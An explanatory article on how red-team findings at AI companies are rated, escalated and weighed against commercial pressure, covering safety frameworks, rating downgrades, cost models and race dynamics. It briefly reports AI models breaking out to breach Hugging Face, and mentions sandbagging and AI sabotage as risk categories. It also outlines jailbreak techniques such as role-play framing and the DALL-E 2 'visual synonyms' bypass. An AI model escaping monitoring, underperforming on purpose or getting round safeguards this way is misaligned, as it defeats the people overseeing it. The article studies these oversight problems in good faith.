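# Internal safety reporting at AI companies and how commercial pressure affects it

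## Red teams, safety frameworks and the route to a release decision

Companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. Internal safety reporting is how testers tell the people who decide on the release what they found. The testers' job is to find problems, but the managers who read their results are often also responsible for the launch date and revenue. Companies can fail to act on warnings. Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that OpenAI did not act on several warning signs before its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

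### What a red team does

A red team is a group, inside or outside a company, that attacks or probes a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. The term comes from the military, where one group played the enemy to test a plan, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, define red teaming broadly, as a search for a model's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse.

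Testers attack a language model mostly with text. A tester may ask outright for forbidden help. If the model refuses, the tester may spread the request over a long conversation or set up a role-play that makes the harmful answer look like part of a story. *Reality Check* (2025) lists both among the usual techniques. Testers also use software, including other AI models, to generate attacks in bulk.

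Unlike red teaming, a routine benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, so anyone can run it again and compare one model with another. It covers only what its designers thought of in advance, whereas a red team can change course as it learns how a model behaves and can look for the worst case. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Testers found that it sometimes replied, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards against the behaviour and automated tests to detect it. Red teaming often contributes to benchmarks in this way, as prompts written by human testers are turned into automated tests that are easy to repeat.

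This flexibility means that two red teams may get different results. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that the outcome depends on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), researchers have not agreed on what the exercise should cover or how to assess it, and some worry that companies may perform it more for show than for safety.

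### What a finding contains

A finding is a documented result of red teaming that may bear on whether a model is safe to use or release. A useful finding has five parts. The author first describes the behaviour, attaching the prompts and the model's outputs, and then states which version of the model the team tested and with which safeguards and tools. The author also reports the success rate, because a model's output varies between attempts and an attack that works once may fail the next ten times. The last two parts are the possible harm, including who might cause it and who might suffer it, and a proposed remedy, such as further training, a filter on the output or a limit on who gets access.

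Practice varies around this pattern. Ahmad and her co-authors, describing OpenAI's work with outside testers up to late 2024, say a tester's record includes the prompts and outputs, the category of the problem, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Without the notes, a later reader who disagrees with the rating has no reasoning to check.

Test conditions can also affect how much a finding is worth. A company may give testers an early version of a model with no safeguards, which helps it learn what the model can do at its most dangerous. But Ahmad and colleagues note that such results can be obsolete once the company adds safeguards or updates the model. Testing the finished product avoids that problem but leaves less time to fix anything. A reviewer may therefore be right to discount a finding because it came from an early version, provided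 someone has checked that the later version behaves better.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safety reports

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model shows them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests advanced models. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take certain measures if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

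The "if" in such a commitment is a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The framework requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before it deploys a model at that level. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development.

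Words like "sufficiently" leave much to judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. They found phrases such as "may consider" applied to steps as serious as pausing development, and often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice.

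Companies also revise these documents. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company released a substantially different version on 24 February 2026. The edition in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on "Risk Reports", with provisions for publishing them and having outsiders review them.

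A safety report, often called a system card or model card, is the document on tests and risks that a company publishes with a model. It typically covers how the company trained the model, what the tests before release showed and what limitations remain. For most outsiders, it is the main source on what a red team found.

### From test to disclosure

Companies organise the work in different ways, but the path of a finding usually has five steps.

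| Step | Who usually acts | What the step can change |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Red team members, engineers, outside experts | Which behaviours anyone looks for, in which version of the model, and how thoroughly |
| Severity rating | The author proposes a level; a reviewer or safety manager settles it | Who must see the finding and what must follow |
| Escalation | Safety managers, then an internal review group | How much of the evidence reaches people with authority, and how soon |
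| Release decision | Senior executives | Whether the model launches, when, for whom and with which safeguards |
| Disclosure | Safety, legal and communications staff | What customers, regulators and the public can learn |

The scope and timing of a test are set before there are any findings to report. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They report that testing often happened after the product was finished and just before its public release, when little time remained to change the design. One tester at a social media company worked from an assigned list of keywords, and his team discussed nothing outside it, which shows how a narrow assignment can keep a problem from becoming a finding. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience and several worked at universities, so the interviews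 are only weak evidence about the largest American developers.

A severity rating records how serious a company judges a finding to be, and it determines who must see the finding and what must happen next. According to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, the chip maker NVIDIA applies a similar scale to whole models. At the third of its five levels, engineering teams document the results and safeguards, with periodic review, but no senior manager has to sign off. At the fourth, the head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment.

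Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it. Thresholds make part of this automatic. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats them as an escalation mechanism in which a model that crosses a threshold gets closer scrutiny. Below the threshold, escalation depends on the rating and on the people involved. Executives seldom have time to read 200 transcripts, so they are more likely to see a summary, and whoever writes it chooses what to leave out.

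Executives usually have several options when deciding on a release. They can launch on time with an extra filter, restrict the model to selected customers, postpone, or cancel. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A finding may also lead the company to fix a safeguard before release, which is the purpose of testing and review. Red teamers testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 got round its block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for permitted things that look like forbidden ones. The company strengthened the block before launch.

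Companies usually disclose test results when they launch a model, though they can do so sooner. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on tests over the preceding days and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

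### An invented example: 6 successes in 200 attempts

A single finding can leave a lot of room for judgement. In a hypothetical case, nine days before launch, a red team gets a new model to complete a harmful task in 6 of 200 attempts.

The observed success rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. Because the sample is fairly small, the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%. If people make 10,000 similar attempts a day after launch, a 3% rate means about 300 succeed each day, and the interval allows for roughly 100 to 600. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, someone who tries 23 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97²³ ≈ 0.50).

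A reviewer could reasonably dispute several of these assumptions. Ordinary users may lack the red team's skill, and 10,000 attempts a day may be far too many or too few. The model's answer might add nothing to what a search engine already offers, in which case 300 successes would do little harm. The finished product may also have a filter that the test version lacked. If that filter stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, about 30 successes a day remain. The risk that the company judges to remain after counting its safeguards is called the residual risk.

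The filter needs its own test, however, and a short one would leave its failure rate uncertain. If the team repeats its 200 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 150 successes a day. A longer test would narrow the range but use up some of the nine days.

### Why the rating is hard to judge from outside

The person who reported this finding may propose a high rating, and the company may record a lower one for several reasons. The reviewer may know that the filter works or that the information is harmless, in which case the lower rating is sound judgement. The reviewer may also make an honest error by treating 3% as rare without multiplying it by the number of attempts. Or the reviewer may understand the finding and lower the rating because a high one would delay the launch. The company's records could show the same entry, "medium,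 filter planned", in each case.

When a company rates a finding lower than its author proposed, it can be hard to tell whether the reason is sound judgement, honest error or commercial pressure. A colleague with access to the transcripts could at least ask what new evidence arrived between the first rating and the second. Outsiders have much less to go on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists testing before release among the areas where the public lacks information. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before the model is released.

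## How a finding is rated and where the rating can fall

Companies use safety frameworks to grade whole models. The frameworks set out what must happen when a model reaches a level such as "High", but not how to grade a single red-team finding, such as the invented one with 6 successes in 200 attempts. Staff grade findings under internal rules that companies seldom publish, and managers weigh the graded findings when they judge the model. A finding can therefore be downgraded before anyone compares the model with a threshold, and again during that comparison.

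### Who rates and who decides

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* when it rated its Astra model in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It is working on a replacement, and said on 18 August that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A second document, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California and European Union law, but keeps the older framework as the foundation.

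The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff assess models using automated tests and slower studies by experts, including red teams. They write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a group of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, request stronger protections or delay the rollout, according to the newsletter AiNews. In practice, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

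The advisory group is separate from the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy covers four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by a misaligned AI system, and the automation of research. For each, internal experts assess the residual risk and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member designated to carry out the policy, who together make the final determination.

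They then send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects part of the board. The policy ordinarily requires them only to inform the board and the trust, not to get their approval. But a tester's objection is more likely to reach the board and the trust in comments sent with the report than in a summary written by someone else. At least 200 employees also receive the full, unredacted report. The weakness is that Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release. It must analyse a new model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

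Dedicated risk officers are rare at AI companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for documenting such a role, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. They note that other high-risk industries use risk officers to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Early-warning tests should alert staff before a model reaches one of these levels. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For levels concerning AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The February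 2025 version left approval to corporate bodies inside Google, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council.

### How far trained raters disagree

Two competent people can grade the same evidence differently even when neither is under pressure. Computer security offers some of the best data on this because the industry has long shared a scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers fixed questions about a software flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0. One answer can change the category. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily read a system's confidential data scores 7.5. If the rater decides that a victim must first click on something, the score is 6.5, or "medium".

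*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently, even for very common kinds of flaw. In a follow-up survey with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to the same vulnerabilities.

Experts who judge AI output may agree even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), three certified psychiatrists rated a language model's responses using the same instructions and a calibrated scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean almost none. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong rating could do the most damage. Interviews suggested they held coherent but incompatible views of good care, so more training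 in the scoring guide might not have helped much.

Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, and neither study involved people grading red-team findings inside an AI company. Still, a one-level drop from the author's rating to the reviewer's seems ordinary. The direction of many such changes would be more informative. A log in which reviewers lowered 40 ratings and raised 2 would need explaining, though the cause could be that authors habitually overrate their own findings.

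### From "high" to "medium" on the same data

In the invented example, the company rates a finding "high" if it expects 200 or more successes a day after launch, and "medium" if it expects fewer. A high rating blocks the launch until someone fixes the problem. The red team's result implied about 300 a day, so the finding starts as high. A reviewer can lower it to medium in at least six ways without lying or changing any number in the red team's report.

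One way to lower a rating is to narrow the scope. Suppose the model could run code in 80 of the 200 attempts, and 5 of the 6 successes came from those. If the product will launch without that feature, the reviewer may count only the other 120 attempts, which produced one success. That is a rate of 0.8%, or about 83 successes a day, so the rating falls to medium. This reasoning fails if the company switches the feature on a month later and nobody reopens the rating. One success in 120 is also weak evidence, compatible with a true rate as high as 4.6%, or 460 successes a day.

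Frameworks are also limited in scope. OpenAI's has High and Critical levels for its "tracked" categories, but in 2025 the company was still developing threat models and tests for its "research" categories. The Decoder lists sandbagging, meaning a model's deliberate underperformance in a test, among the research categories. A red team that catches a model hiding its abilities may therefore have no High threshold to compare the finding with. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

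Reviewers may also demand that someone reproduce the result, which is reasonable because testers sometimes misread an output or use the wrong version of a model. But a behaviour that appears in 3% of attempts will usually not appear in a short repeat. If an engineer tries ten times, the chance of never seeing it is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The engineer then writes "could not reproduce", and the reviewer lowers the rating. The engineer would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The ten failures are still evidence, so it makes sense to add them to the original sample. That gives 6 successes in 210 attempts, or 286 a day, which is still high.

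Crediting safeguards can change a rating substantially. With the line at 200 successes a day, a filter has to stop only a little more than a third of the 300 daily successes, so a reviewer may feel safe crediting it without a test. If a second run of 200 attempts against the filtered product produced no successes, it would support the medium rating, since even the upper limit of 150 a day is under the line. Without that run, the rating depends on the confidence of whoever built the filter.

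In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter it had relied on as a safeguard, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is. The company then raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed no higher than "low". Frameworks give reviewers little help in deciding how sure to be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a largely favourable comparison with the previous version, AI Lab Watch complained that the sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance.

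An underestimate can also leave a model without a safeguard it needs. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made closer monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, and this monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing.

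A reviewer can lower a finding's rating by counting only what the new model adds to a known problem. If the company's current product fails in 4 of 200 attempts (2%) and the new model fails in 6 (3%), the increase is one percentage point, or 100 successes a day, which rates as medium. This reasoning has some merit, because holding back the new model would not prevent the 200 successes a day that the old one allows. But three releases that each add 100 a day would raise the total from zero to 300, even though each was rated medium. With samples this small, the difference between 4 and 6 successes could also be chance. Anthropic's policy addresses a related problem at the level of whole models. The company promises to acknowledge a risk that is significant in absolute terms, even if its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

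Deferral postpones the fix without changing the evidence. The reviewer records "medium, fix in two weeks", the model launches, and about 4,200 attempts succeed (300 a day for 14 days) before the fix arrives, if it arrives on time. If the launch is limited and the first customers make only 500 attempts a day, the company can expect 15 successes a day, or 210 over the two weeks, so the lower rating is easier to defend. Anthropic's policy as of May 2025 allowed for this sort of delay. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, Anthropic committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could.

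Finally, the rating depends on whether the manager requires proof of danger or proof of safety. The red team's estimate, roughly 100 to 600 successes a day, spans the threshold between medium and high. A manager who requires proof of danger can choose medium because the true figure may be 100, while one who requires proof of safety can choose high because it may be 600, and both would be reading the data correctly. A larger test could resolve the disagreement. If it found 60 successes in 2,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 230 to 380 a day, and both managers would have to choose high. But the launch is nine days away, so the team may not have time for 2,000 attempts.

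Companies have sometimes required themselves to show that a model is safe. Anthropic's October 2024 revision called for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. In August 2026, OpenAI announced its concern about Astra when it could not rule out the danger but had not yet established it.

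The automation of AI research shows how much the choice can matter. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an outside evaluator, replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion, which is different from saying that the risk was high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November about the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

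Five days later Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before and put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the safety report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Still, someone who read only the safety report would have got a milder impression.

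### Changing the rule

A company can also lower a finding's rating by raising the threshold. If the threshold in the example rises from 200 successes a day to 400, the finding becomes medium and nobody has to argue about the evidence. A company can have good reasons to do this, because people write thresholds before they have seen the models the thresholds will apply to.

Anthropic's published list of changes contains several cases:

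- In October 2024 the company turned a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help into a checkpoint that leads to more tests. It had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first considered, did not need the stricter safeguards.
- On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. Its reasoning was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard.
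- In July 2026 it clarified its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons.

Each change has a stated reason, and the timing of the second does not prove why it was made. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such a list and the reasons for each change, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. The distinction is hard to judge even with that information. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading company to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a company to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He would still prefer companies to honour thresholds when crossing them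 seems harmless.

In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic changed a threshold and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include making a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

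Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. In return, it introduced Risk Reports, provisions for outside review and a public "roadmap" of safety goals, though it says the goals are not hard commitments. When announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said these measures would improve transparency and accountability.

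Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safety measures, it must match them before going ahead. The policy does not require a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, or safeguards that outsiders cannot assess, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. A pause would probably hurt Anthropic most in this last situation, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

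As an extra check, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a risk that other companies already impose.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

Ten months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

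OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on the clause. The company commits to first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to AiNews, OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm.

Other companies have had similar provisions. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had also included the idea before 2026. In a footnote to the October 2024 edition, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

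The argument for such clauses depends on how many harmful users would otherwise go to the rival. In the invented example, suppose a competitor's model will already complete the same task. If 80% of the 300 daily successes would have happened there anyway, the new model adds only 60, and the company can call the finding medium. If the share is only 20%, the new model adds 240 and the finding stays high. That share depends on prices, how well each product works and how determined the users are, so a red team cannot measure it by testing its own model. The people with the best information about customers are likely to work in sales.

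Stelling and colleagues warn that rival clauses, which measure risk against competitors, could also let standards fall collectively over time. No single company would see this effect in its own figures. For example, if Company A relaxes a requirement because of Company B's release, Company C can cite A to relax its own, and B can cite both when it next revises its framework. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the norm slows this process but does not stop it, because the norm itself can fall.

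Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", but describes recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and said so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then became more interested in the practice. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was nine months after it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and says it hopes to formalise them over time.

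## Why a manager may gain from a lower rating

A pause like Anthropic's costs a company sales, and its customers may go to a rival in the meantime. If the company releases a dangerous model instead, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. A simple cost model can show when a company would profit from a launch that the public would prefer it to delay.

### The cost of delay and the cost of harm

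The model has four quantities. B is what the company loses if it delays the launch to fix a problem, and p is the probability that launching without the fix causes serious harm. L_private is what that harm would cost the company in lawsuits, fines and lost customers. L_social is the loss that harm would cause to everyone, including the company. For simplicity, suppose the delay removes the risk completely.

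A company that cares only about money launches when p × L_private is below B. Society would want a delay when p × L_social is above B. The company therefore switches from launching to delaying when p reaches B / L_private, while society would want it to switch when p reaches B / L_social.

Suppose that delay costs $50 million, and that serious harm would cost the company $2 billion and everyone together $20 billion. The company's cut-off is then a 2.5% probability of harm ($50 million ÷ $2 billion), while society's is 0.25%. Between these cut-offs, the company gains by launching but society loses. At 1%, for example, the company's expected loss from harm is $20 million, less than the cost of delay, but the expected loss to everyone is $200 million, four times the cost of delay.

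Nobody can observe p, so the company has to decide using an estimate. If a tester puts the probability at 3%, the expected loss is $60 million and the company should delay even if it considers only its own interest. If a reviewer puts it at 2%, the expected loss is $40 million and the company should launch. Tests can rarely settle a one-percentage-point difference, especially since they measure how often an attack works, not how often a successful attack leads to a disaster. A manager who wants to launch can therefore accept the lower estimate in good faith.

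Managers also have costs of their own. Suppose a manager will lose a $200,000 bonus if the launch slips and $2 million in future earnings if the product causes serious harm. The manager's cut-off is then 10%, four times the company's. If there is an even chance that the manager will have changed jobs before the harm comes to light, and will therefore escape the blame, the cut-off rises to 20%. The manager is also weighing a certain loss in the near future against harm that may never happen or may be years away.

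The model leaves out conscience, which can matter a great deal. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they worry about harm from AI. If the company gives other people's losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own, it will act as if harm would cost it $3.8 billion, and its cut-off will fall from 2.5% to about 1.3%.

It also assumes that delay costs society no more than it costs the company, which may be wrong, because users also lose out when a useful product arrives late. If a delay cost users a further $450 million, society's cut-off would rise to 2.5%, the same as the company's, and there would be no conflict. For instance, a company that believes its product will speed up medical research has an honest reason to think that caution harms the public as well as the company.

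### How rivals and liability move the cut-offs

When a rival launches a similar model, each week of delay costs the company more because customers can go elsewhere. Suppose this raises B for the company from $50 million to $150 million. The company's cut-off then triples to 7.5%. Society's cut-off stays at 0.25% if the extra $100 million is revenue that the rival would otherwise collect.

Liability, by contrast, lowers the cut-off by making the company pay for more of the harm. If courts made it pay half of the $20 billion, its cut-off would fall to 0.5%. But if it could pay no more than $5 billion before going bankrupt, its cut-off would be 1%, even if a court awarded more.

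| Invented case | Cost of delay to the company | Cost of harm to the company | Company delays above | Society wants delay above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| A rival has launched | $150 million | $2 billion | 7.5% | 0.25% |
| Company liable for half the harm | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Liable for half, but can pay only $5 billion | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% | 0.25% |

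The risk of exposure can deter a company even when no harm follows. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that outsiders discover a developer's disregard for safety, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. In the launch example, a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in business this way would add $100 million to the expected cost of launching, which alone is twice the cost of delay. But this deterrent depends on outsiders being able to discover the problem, and a low severity rating in a confidential file makes that less likely.

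### Races between companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects AI safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

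If the race ends safely, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster leaves every team with 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains that a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, but this encourages its competitors to do the same.

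In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, more enmity leads to less safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the other team gets nothing from the leader's victory, so it will accept any risk to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its safety level down to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5. To win, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, for an expected payoff of less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the other team has no reason to take that risk.

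The teams in this race cut safety because they lose a lot by coming second, which corresponds to a high B in the launch model. They cut it even though the winner would lose everything in a disaster, so their motive isn't that someone else would bear the harm. Liability may therefore do less to change a company's behaviour in a close race than it would for a company with no serious rival.

According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it. In the example, a leading team that knows its exact lead also knows how much it must cut safety to stay ahead.

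Later models disagree about whether a bigger potential disaster makes companies more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it may make no difference when everyone shares the loss. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway will suffer the catastrophe whether it waits or not, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), find that high risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms, while low risk sustains it. In their model, firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Information about capabilities can therefore help rivals hold each other to a slower pace, even though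 it can be dangerous in a single race, where it helps a team trim its safety.

Some researchers doubt that competition would drive safety very low. In *AI races*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this outcome is unlikely because two competing laboratories would both prefer several alternatives, such as choosing at random which of them drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research. The argument is more convincing for two laboratories that can enforce an agreement than for five that can't check what the others are doing.

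Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put participants in pairs and had each choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The basic structure follows earlier models, such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and has a lower immediate payoff.

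The experiment did not confirm its main hypotheses. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those who faced 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the strongest predictor was the opponent's previous choice. An unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by roughly 80% to 90%. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

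People playing a game for small sums are a poor substitute for executives with a product to launch, but the result suggests that a manager may respond more to a rival's latest release than to a change in the estimated danger. If so, a severity rating would have less influence when a competitor is ahead.

### How bad news softens on its way up

The race models treat each company as one person who knows the risks. In a real company, the executive who decides on a launch usually hears about the risks through several other people, each of whom may soften the message a little.

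In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Rosen and Tesser showed that people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Students who had come to take part in an experiment learned that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home. Some heard that the call was about good news and others that it was about bad news. When the other participant arrived, the students with bad news were more likely to leave out what kind of news it was. They had not caused the bad news and had no money at stake, so commercial pressure cannot explain their behaviour.

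Employees have more to lose. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people in industries such as finance, consulting and media for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). They found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some also feared punishment, such as losing their job, and others thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and the issues ranged well beyond safety, so the figure does not show how often testers at AI companies keep quiet.

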